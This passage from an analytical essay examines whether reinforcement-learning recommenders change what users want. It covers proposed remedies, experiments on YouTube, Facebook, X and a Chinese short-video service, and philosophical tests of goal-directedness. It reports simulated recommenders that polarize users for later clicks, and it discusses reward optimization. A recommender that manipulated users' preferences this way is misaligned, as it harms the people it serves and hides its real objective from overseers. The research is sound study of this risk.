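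Keeping recommenders myopic looks like a simpler remedy. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a version in which several models jointly choose each item. The model that represents the user would not use RL, but models for other parties, such as creators, could. However, a model that maximizes a creator's future audience is also rewarded when users come to like that creator more, so the incentive to shift preferences could return through the creators' models.

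*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why horizon length can't settle the matter. A longer horizon lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, and gives the influence time to yield more reward, as with item B. In one of the paper's examples, turning a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile from the third step.

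They also prove a result for simple cases in which a user can change once and can't change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the user is always the better policy over a long enough horizon. Item B meets this condition, because 0.7 is more than 0.5.

But a short horizon can leave out the later harms of influence, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. Shortening the horizon would therefore protect Bob from conspiracy videos but expose him to clickbait.

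Kanwal and Tran would limit the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a user's expected preferences under a recommender with those under a baseline, and set two limits:

distance from baseline at each step ≤ cap

sum of the distances over all steps ≤ budget

They have not tested the idea, and their formulas don't quite match their aims. They intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but it limits how far people are from the baseline, so a recommender could move someone all the way to the cap in a day. The budget adds up the distance at every step, so one lasting change, such as a new love of opera, counts again each day until the budget runs out. A company would also have to apply the limits to each person separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender moved left-wing users to the left and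 right-wing users to the right, so the average across everyone would hardly have moved.

### Which preferences are the user's own

Penalties, path-specific objectives and limits on influence all compare the user with a version of her that the recommender has not changed. The choice of version can reverse the verdict. In the two-item example, it decides which item is better for a newcomer over five steps:

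| Whose tastes score all five steps | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| The user before the first step | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The user at each step | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| The user after the last step | 2.5 | 3.5 |

RL recommenders use the middle row because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, whereas a frozen model of her preferences uses the top row.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such standards and find a serious weakness in each. Judging by the user's final preferences rewards a system for whatever it can persuade her to want. Judging by her initial preferences can lock her into them and even make her miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. They also consider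 a cautious rule that allows a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In several of their examples, only doing nothing passes.

The numbers don't show which standard is right. Most people would want the bottom row if B were a language course and the top row if B were a channel that makes people angrier.

Using a random recommender as the baseline avoids choosing between a user's earlier and later preferences, but it is not neutral either. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random feeds as a practical substitute for their ideal, a person who could see everything available and choose freely. In their simulation, the random feed moved users about 50° around the circle. On a real service, a random feed would draw on a catalog that creators made with the existing recommender in mind. Some users may also have no earlier preference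 to go back to. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that using a recommender helps people form their preferences, which economists call preference construction.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that these baselines all ignore whether a person welcomes the change. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste. They want recommenders to learn such meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A service could warn people how an item might change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it infers about their tastes, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. They admit that a recommender might then manipulate the meta-preferences instead.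 The warnings would also require predicting how each item affects each person, which is harder than the predictions Carroll and colleagues made for simulated users.

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the case. For teaching software, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change students. They concede that comparing people with how they would be without the system is a poor standard when their preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. A feed that kept showing casino videos to a man already addicted to gambling could stay well within both of Kanwal and Tran's limits.

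## Whether real recommenders change what people want

Preferences shifted in the simulations because the researchers had given their simulated users preferences that could shift. Only experiments on people can show whether real preferences shift, and arguments over those experiments often conflate three claims. The first is that what a feed shows changes what people do. The second is that it changes what they want, so that they would choose differently from the same selection. The third is that the system recommends items because they change what people want.

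A recommender can change what people do without changing what they want, and it can change what they want without exploiting that change. A cafeteria that stops selling fruit changes what people eat, though they may like fruit as much as ever. A radio station that plays one song all summer may give listeners a taste for it without anyone planning it. Most of the experiments so far measured behavior, and several also measured opinions or tastes, but none could detect a recommender exploiting a change in taste.

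### Ratings that pull on tastes

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on whether a predicted rating changes how much people say they like something. In the first, 206 people watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a number that the researchers presented as a recommender's prediction of their rating. The researchers had made it up. It was 4.5 for some people and 1.5 for others, and it moved the average rating:

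| When viewers saw the prediction | Prediction of 4.5 | Prediction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before, from a system still in early development | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the 0.7-star gap in the top row shrank to a quarter of a star, which could be due to chance.

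The middle row makes it doubtful that the prediction changed anyone's enjoyment. People who saw it only after the episode had already enjoyed the episode or not, yet their ratings moved almost as far. The prediction probably changed how they turned their experience into a rating. Adomavicius and colleagues call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they are given and adjust it too little. They also think that people construct a preference when asked for one, in which case there may be no fixed taste for the prediction to distort.

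In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars. Among the 197 participants, the ratings of those who saw raised predictions and those who saw lowered ones differed by about half a star. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* describes later work in which recommendations also changed how much people would pay.

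Participants rated each item right after seeing it, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted. Even a brief effect could matter for a recommender that learns from ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the distorted ratings go back into the system and give it an inaccurate picture of what people like.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 listeners heard ten-second excerpts of songs they had already rated. Before each excerpt, a system predicted whether the listener would like or dislike it. Predictions of dislike lowered the ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 on a nine-point scale, and predictions of liking raised the ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Predictions of dislike lowered ratings more when the system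 was usually right.

All this concerns labels attached to items. A feed that just starts the next video for viewers shows them no number to anchor on, so any effect it has on their tastes must come from the videos themselves.

### Bots that copy real viewers

A man who watches a lot of far-right video on YouTube may have been led there by its recommendations, or he may have gone looking for it. His viewing history can't settle this, because it doesn't show what he would have watched without the recommender. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this with automated accounts. They took 125 stretches of viewing, each 120 videos long, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these stretches, 93 came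 from the roughly 1% of histories dominated by far-right channels, and the rest came from centrist viewers.

For each stretch, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the real user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions. Of these three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the home page.

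The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the user. The difference was 0.016 to 0.047, depending on the rule, on a scale where partisan scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. It was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right video in the user's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences explain most of what they watch and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

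They also found that users who watched several far-right videos close together tended to watch more partisan videos later, but accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations after such a burst did not shift in the same way. One of the researchers, Amir Ghasemian, attributed the later viewing to "a change in user preferences toward more partisan videos" (quoted by Brown, in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). It is unclear whether the burst changed the users or was an early sign of a change that had started elsewhere. If the videos changed them, the study most often quoted in YouTube's defense also supports the claim that exposure changes preferences.

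The study measures a user's "preference" as the gap between what he watched and what an automated account following a simple rule watched. The automated account has no tastes that recommendations could change. The gap includes videos the user found through search, links on other sites and channels he subscribes to. It also includes any taste that earlier recommendations gave him. If YouTube made him more interested in far-right videos in 2018, the study would count that interest in 2022 as his own.

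That last limitation was useful in a second experiment, which measured how fast YouTube revises its estimate of a user's preferences. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to a centrist's viewing history. The sidebar stopped offering far-right videos after 30 to 40 more videos, though the home page still showed a few after 90. YouTube's estimate changed without any change in a person's preferences, because no person was using the accounts.

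Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm and, by its own account, cut viewing of borderline content by 50% to 70%. They also squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded.

### Swapping one feed for another

Studies that use bots can measure what a recommender offers, but not how it affects people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looks like YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, one group saw three recommendations on the same side of the issue and one on the other, while a second group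 saw two of each. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and immediately after it. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. But the mix of videos on offer would have shifted even random choices by about 12 points, so the change in viewing doesn't require any change in taste.

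Opinions barely moved. The first three experiments could reliably detect a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but almost every comparison detected none. The two exceptions came from one experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Among moderates, the choice of opening video had larger effects than the slant of the recommendations. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the choice and showed some people steadily more extreme videos about the minimum wage, which did not change opinions substantially either.

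Slanted recommendations also changed how long some people stayed. Moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another. A recommender trained on watch time could learn from such differences which slant to show each user. The experimental site did not learn from them because the researchers had fixed its rules in advance.

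Researchers working with Meta ran the largest trials on live services, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on each service. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the services and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments also found no change in attitudes when people saw fewer reshared posts or less content from sources that agreed with them.

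Germain Gauthier, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues suspected that the Meta trials came too late because a first exposure to a ranked feed has a lasting effect, so turning the ranking off years later changes little, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Their 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature*, had 4,965 active US users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks and compared them by which feed they had used before. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who moved the other way did not become less conservative.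 Neither move changed which party people identified with.

The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the feed was gone, which partly explains why the effect on opinion lasted. Such an effect can come from the accounts a person follows, which keep supplying the same posts, without any deep change in the person. Still, following an account is a choice about what to see from then on, so it is the closest thing in these trials to a preference shift.

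A 2025 paper in *Science* by Piccardi and colleagues tested the order of posts more directly. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X for ten days with software that reordered their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the software moved them up or down. People shown more of these posts felt about two points colder toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people shown fewer felt about two points warmer. The method didn't require X's permission, so outside researchers can use it. The experiment is evidence that exposure affects these feelings, but it doesn't show what X's own ranking is optimized for, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

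All these trials measured political opinions, which are only loosely related to the changes in users that would raise a recommender's reward. A system trained on watch time gets more reward if someone comes to enjoy political videos, whatever she thinks about the minimum wage. An experiment could therefore find no polarization even if its participants had come to want more arguments about politics.

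### The sleep reminders

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video services asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, its ranking software added a small bonus to the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each user's bonus ended once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

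The campaign backfired. That week, late-night use was 14.75% higher among users with the bonus than among the others, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the bonus ended, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Only 18% of users with the bonus had a clip in their feeds, against 2% of the others, so the effect on those who received one because of the campaign was much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that one short clip nearly doubled these users' late-night use.

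Their explanation is that the system had been showing too few celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little chance to learn that they would. The campaign worked as forced exploration. People responded to the clips, the system learned from the responses, and it kept serving related videos after the campaign ended.

If they are right, people watched more because the system had found a taste they already had. But the campaign could also have given them a new taste, which the system then followed, and the records may look alike in both cases. Suppose 30% of users love item B and always click on it, and the rest never do. If the service shows B to everyone once and then only to those who clicked, the click rate jumps from 30% to 100%, though nobody's taste has changed. In the earlier example of two items, the click rate for B also jumps after the first showing,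 from 30% to 70%, because seeing it changes everyone. The service can tell the two cases apart only by showing B again to everyone, including the people who ignored it. If tastes are fixed, the second click rate is 30% again rather than 70%.

Luo and colleagues had no such repeat showing, so they split viewing in each category into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of those that the user watches

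Users watched a larger share of what the system offered them, but the increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. If the clips had worked like advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been larger for celebrity videos and similar ones. The recommendations did follow that pattern, with relatively more videos from categories that fans of celebrity videos also watch, such as games, anime and sports, and relatively fewer about books and farming. The campaign's change to the ranking did not apply to live streams, and time spent on them stayed the same.

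This is decent evidence that the system learned, but weaker evidence that people didn't change. The share of videos people watch also rises when the system picks better videos within a category, so it doesn't measure taste alone. Games' share of recommendations rose 3.9% that week and celebrity entertainment's only 1.5%, which is odd if the system mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the biggest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Those people did show the biggest relative change, but the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. The researchers also concede that they can't fully exclude an advertising effect, for example if the clips made people fonder of the whole service.

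A recommender may have first discovered a preference and then strengthened it. For example, it can learn that someone mildly likes gaming videos and then, by showing them to her every night for two months, make her like them much more. Researchers could not tell from the usage figures when it began to change her taste.

### Why short trials miss slow drift

Liu and colleagues defend their 23-minute sessions by comparing them with the persuasion experiments that *PNAS* had published over the previous decade, in which the median exposure lasted 101 seconds. Many such experiments changed people's minds. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that one evening on YouTube radicalizes the average viewer, but it doesn't address changes that build up over months, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

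Suppose each session with a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.001 on the scale used in the experiments, a twentieth of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. If the changes added up without fading, daily sessions would move that opinion by 0.365 in a year, more than a third of the whole scale. Real changes probably do fade, so the total would be smaller, but measuring a single session can't show how much smaller.

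Longer trials have a different problem if they take away a feed that people have used for years. If ranked feeds had already moved a Facebook user by 0.1, and that change wore off by 1% a week once the feed was gone, three months of a chronological feed would move her back by only about 0.012. The trial would find almost no effect, although the feed had a large one. The experiment on X could detect more because some participants started with the chronological feed, but seven weeks is still short, and most of those people had probably seen ranked feeds on other services.

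Also, when an experiment replaces one person's feed, her friends still see the ranked feed, and creators still make posts that rank well in it. If the ranking has made everybody's posts angrier, her chronological feed contains the angrier posts too. Barlacchi and colleagues list short observation periods among the limits of live experiments, which is one reason researchers in this field turn to simulations.

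A longer study alone wouldn't settle the last of the three claims. A chronological feed and a ranked feed differ in almost everything they show. If their users differed after five years, that would be evidence about ranking in general, because a ranker that predicts only the next click could have caused the difference.

### A test for a long-horizon system

To test whether planning ahead makes a recommender change people more, a company would have to compare two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards. Kuaishou could compare its retention policy with one that has the same network and inputs but is trained only on immediate responses. It would assign people to the two policies at random, keep them in the same group for a year, and train each policy only on data from its own group. Luo and colleagues think shared training data may have narrowed the difference in their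 experiment.

Viewing time can't serve as the main measure, because it rises both when the system gets better at predicting what people like and when people change. The company would need to show everyone in both groups the same few randomly chosen videos, as probes, every few weeks. Because the probes are chosen without using either system's data about users, better selection can't explain a difference in how the groups respond. With a million people in each group and a 10% chance that someone watches a given probe, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points would probably be real.

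After the year, the company would put everyone on the same feed and continue the probes. If the gap closed within days, the long-horizon feed had probably affected people's mood or momentary habits. If it lasted for months, their tastes had probably changed, provided the common feed ignored whatever users had followed or watched during the trial. Otherwise, that history could sustain the gap even if tastes hadn't changed, much as followed accounts carried the effect forward on X.

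A lasting gap would still not prove exploitation, because the long-horizon policy might change people as a side effect of something else. The company would also have to show videos at random and measure how much each kind changes people's later responses to the probes. It could then check whether, among videos with equal immediate appeal, the long-horizon policy favors those that make people more interested in whatever brings them back, while its twin does not. If so, the policy would come close to meeting Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

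Even then, a video might raise later responses by introducing someone to a subject she would always have liked. Probes on subjects she had often seen before the trial would reduce this problem, because she would already have had the chance to find out whether she liked them.

Companies have already run parts of such a test. YouTube served partly random recommendations to 5% of its users for its REINFORCE experiment, and Kuaishou kept two groups apart for 100 days. Outside researchers can reorder feeds and insert probes with software like that of Piccardi and colleagues, but they can't train the twin. The company would have to train it, and would risk a year of lower retention among half the participants.

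## Whether a recommender counts as goal-directed

Even if Kuaishou ran that year-long comparison and found that its retention policy favors videos that change people's tastes, the software may never have wanted to change anyone. But philosophers and computer scientists have worked out tests for goals that don't depend on wanting. Several of these tests count a system as goal-directed if it chooses its actions because of their effects on some outcome, so that it would choose differently if the effects were different.

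The tests are easiest to compare on three systems. The first predicts the next click and sorts items by its predictions. The second is the same predictor after years of A/B tests in which the company kept whichever version brought more people back. The third is a policy trained on engagement over a long horizon, which ranges from a few hours to many visits in published systems. Each system chooses between items A and B from the earlier example. Users click on A half the time. They click on B 30% of the time at first and 70% once they have seen it.

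### Predicting a feed from its goal

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the machine and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the program runs as written and follows its steps. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as having certain information and goals and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought it didn't matter whether such a computer really has desires. People may take whichever stance suits their purpose, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairman will choose differently.

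The design stance is enough for the next-click predictor. Saying that it wants the next click leads to the same predictions as saying that it sorts posts by the chance of a click. Assuming it has a longer-term goal makes the predictions worse, because that goal favors showing newcomers B, and the predictor shows them A.

The long-horizon policy also has a short design description, since it sorts by a learned value. But outsiders can't use that description without knowing the values. They can instead use the policy's goal of getting more clicks in the long run to predict that newcomers will see B, although B starts out less popular. They will predict general tendencies better than particular videos, because to predict particular videos they would need to know which viewing habits followed which videos in the logs.

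Dennett expected the intentional stance to work wherever selection had shaped a system. His example was a distant planet whose creatures we could understand by asking what would help them survive. A/B tests also select among versions of a recommender. Someone who knows that a company keeps whatever raises return visits can predict some features of the surviving version, but little about what it will show a particular person on a given night.

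Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, meaning a list of which output follows which input, or as an agent, meaning a goal and the best way of pursuing it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

chance of an agent = P(behavior given agents) / [P(behavior given agents) + P(behavior given devices)]

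On this view, a stone is plainly a device and a thermostat is a borderline case. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained a network that could play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Even so, saying that this network wanted to win is much simpler than listing its weights.

Suppose an observer watches a feed show B to ten newcomers and ten people who have already seen B. The observer considers two goals, the next click and long-run clicks. By the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, this behavior has a probability of 1/42 among agents and 1/121 among devices, so the chance that the feed is an agent is 74%. A next-click predictor, which shows A to newcomers and B to the others, also gets 74%, with the next click as its goal. The method therefore rates both systems as probable agents and distinguishes them by their goals. It would also give 74% to a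 feed that always showed B because an engineer had written that rule.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much better a goal predicts behavior than chance does. One of their examples is a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing preferences. If a system chooses between two options and takes the one that serves the goal 80% of the time, its score is

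0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A random system scores 0, and one that always takes the better option scores 0.69. A feed that shows newcomers B 80% of the time scores 0.19 both for long-run clicks and for making people like B. It also scores 0.19 for avoiding the next click, because the measure treats minimizing something as equally goal-directed as maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign on the score could mark this last case. To separate the first two goals, an observer would need a choice where the better option depends on the goal, such as whether to show an item that keeps people watching without changing their tastes.

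Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this difficulty is general. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its path through a maze doesn't show which. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that each captures only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that the usual models assume a single agent, and that the calculations become intractable when two agents respond to each other. YouTube's creators and viewers respond to its recommender. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. These arguments count against a final yes or no on whether any feed is goal-directed. They are weaker objections to comparing two feeds under the same model, which is what an auditor would need.

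Poor results are also weak evidence that a system lacks a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can build a mediocre tower and still score 1. Kuaishou's policy raised app openings by less than half a percent, but it controls only eight weights and may already achieve most of the gain they allow.

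### Changing what a recommendation does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would follow a different policy if their actions had different effects. The paper argues against tests that look only at behavior, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. The rock blocks the water, but it would do the same thing if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices for profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The feed with the fixed rule to show B does not meet this definition.

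Once training stops, most trained policies would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans showed right-wing posts to left-wing users because, in training, this made them click more on left-wing posts later. If the posts lost that effect, the finished policy would keep showing them and get fewer clicks. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They treat a thermostat the same way. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

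Companies retrain their policies frequently. Facebook retrained its notification network every day, so if people had started responding differently, the notifications would soon have changed too. In a service like that, the main difference between the policy and its training is that the policy adapts later.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to Everitt and colleagues' remedy of rewarding a recommender for the clicks a model of the user predicts. They argue that whether this removes the incentive to change people depends on how the engineers get the model. If they train it on past clicks, as is common, it will reflect how people reacted to what they saw. If recommendations had affected people differently, the model would have predicted different clicks and the recommender would have chosen differently. They say one can interpret the recommender as influencing the user "in a goal-directed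 way".

Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering changes only the influence of recommendations on preferences. Limiting the test to newcomers keeps it from flagging a system that merely serves people whose preferences have already changed. If seeing B changed nobody's preferences, the next-click predictor would still show newcomers A, while the long-horizon policy would switch from B to A.

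Even this narrower version can mislead if the predictor has no data on who is a newcomer. Suppose 60% of the logged showings of B went to people who had seen it before. B's average click rate in the logs is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%, above A's 50%. The predictor therefore shows B to everyone, which it would not do if seeing B had no effect. This changes newcomers, although training never rewarded the predictor for changing them. An auditor would have to check the training objective as well as the counterfactual.

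### Degrees of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics of it. Underspecification means that a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact means that the system's actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness, in the paper's narrower sense, is the degree to which a system acts as if trained for a measurable objective. Long-term planning covers both decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions over a long horizon.

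All three recommenders have the first three marks. Nobody specifies which video should follow which or approves the choice before the user sees it. Only the long-horizon policy clearly has the fourth. Chan and colleagues mention reinforcement learning recommenders at Meta, YouTube and Spotify as examples of increasingly agentic systems already in use. They also cite Krueger and colleagues' simulations as evidence that a simple predictor can shift its users' interests, which they count as an increase in its agency.

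The long-horizon policy gets more or fewer marks depending on how planning is defined. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, uses the same four marks but reserves "long-term planning" for systems that reason about a problem, construct a plan and execute it step by step, which YouTube's and Kuaishou's policies don't do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the complexity of goals. Its lowest grade for an agent is the fairly direct pursuit of a single goal, which describes the next-click predictor. The next grade requires a more complex sequence of actions, which Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender carried out when it sacrificed clicks to polarize its users.

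*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter legal test that Chiappetta and Mahari built from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Its lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". A feed that only scores the items it is given might fall at that level, although Orseau and colleagues would find that its behavior strongly invites us to attribute a goal to it, as the behavior of AlphaGo's reactive network does.

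The table gives the results for the three systems, assuming that the predictor can recognize newcomers:

| Test | Next-click predictor | Same predictor, chosen by A/B tests | Long-horizon policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does a goal help predict it? | No. The sorting rule predicts as much | Partly. The company's metric predicts which versions survive | Yes, for outsiders. It explains why newcomers see B |
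| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | Agent, pursuing the next click | Agent, usually still pursuing the next click | Agent, pursuing later clicks too |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt to different effects? | Yes, when retrained, but only to changes in immediate responses | Yes, through the choice of versions, if tests run long enough | Yes, when retrained, including to changes in later behavior |
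| Kasirzadeh and Evans: would newcomers see the same items if preferences couldn't change? | Yes | Not if a version that shows B won because it changed people | No, if changing people pays within the horizon and the data show it |
| Chan and colleagues: how many marks? | Three. It doesn't look ahead | Three. The tests look ahead but the ranker doesn't | Four, or three if planning must be explicit |

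### Reward and goal

The best-known objection to ascribing goals to trained policies comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was writing about policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE, which YouTube used. Turner argues that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for throwing away trash learns to recognize trash and pick it up, but it has no particular reason to care about the reward.

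Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who pursue that above all. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a training environment is always the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors reaching the goal.

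The same could happen in a feed. If long videos usually preceded long sessions in the logs, REINFORCE would raise the probability of long videos. The trained network might then favor long videos without representing how long people stay.

Turner argues convincingly against the idea that a feed wants engagement, but a policy can change people through learned habit alone. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A recommender of that kind would prefer forged clicks to real ones. User tampering doesn't require that preference, because the clicks it produces are real.

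The objection is also weaker for systems that estimate value directly, such as Facebook's notification network and YouTube's SlateQ ranker, because they represent their expected reward. That estimate need not include anything about how the user will change. Turner allows that the choice of algorithm might matter, and *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disputed his claim for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

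*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, offers a compromise by distinguishing the target states a system's actions aim at from the success metric by which it learned to aim at them. In a video feed, the metric might be watch time and the target state a viewer starting another long video. After training ends, the system only pursues the target states it has learned. A system that keeps learning must also weigh what already works against trying something new, and the post argues that this requires treating reward as something to optimize. This argument applies better to a service that explores and retrains daily than to a frozen network.

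Researchers can also look inside a network for a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through small mazes toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Those moves alone might suggest that the key was its goal. But the researchers also trained probes, small models that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the model and the goal, and some plans several moves long.

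A similar probe could check whether a recommender's network encodes how a video will change the viewer. Finding that it does, and that the network's choices depend on that information, would be stronger evidence of tampering than any pattern in what people see. But the probe would be hard to train, because a company has no record of what its users really want, whereas Arghal and colleagues knew where the goal was in every maze.

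### A horizon is not a plan

YouTube's REINFORCE policy is trained on watch time added up over ten hours, but it doesn't plan. It picks videos for the next page and never considers a sequence, so a critic could still object to calling it goal-directed. But a system can plan without looking ahead in training. The VK team's music software planned up to eight songs ahead with a model trained only on immediate responses. It comes closer to the *AI Agent Index* definition than YouTube's policy does.

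Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender carried out a three-stage strategy without simulating the future. It only looked up the learned value of each kind of post, and no part of the software had to represent the whole strategy.

The objection still matters for how inventive such a system can be. A planner with a good model of its users could find a sequence of recommendations that nobody had tried. A policy trained on logs can find one only if the logs contain something close to it or exploration turns it up. This limit makes new forms of manipulation less likely but does little to prevent common ones.

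### Whose goal it is

Seaver would say that the goal belongs to the people who set the trap. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar view, on which talk of AI agency is a myth that hides the people responsible. They share this concern but reject the view, because they think denying machines any agency makes it harder to notice when people hand over control. They compare handing over control to employing someone. The employer sets a task without saying how to do it, and the two have different information and incentives, but the employer can still be liable for harm the employee does.

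Kenton and colleagues' test can help determine how much of the goal to attribute to the company and how much to its software. Suppose recommendations started to affect people differently and nobody at the company knew. Under Facebook's 2018 formula, the weight of a reshare would have stayed the same until employees noticed and changed it. A long-horizon policy that retrains every day could adapt through training within days, before any employee noticed.

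If the company changes its mind and decides that late-night viewing is bad for people, the training process will keep optimizing the old reward until someone rewrites it. The company therefore has the objective, and the training process finds the means to achieve it. This division is less clear for the A/B-tested predictor, because employees propose the versions and the tests help choose among them.

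The deployed model is the weakest candidate for being goal-directed, at least while it stays fixed. A regulator who asked a company for its model might find only a network that scores videos. To learn what the service is optimizing, the regulator would also need the reward function, the training logs and the record of which versions the company tested and kept.

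## Recommenders that generate the next item

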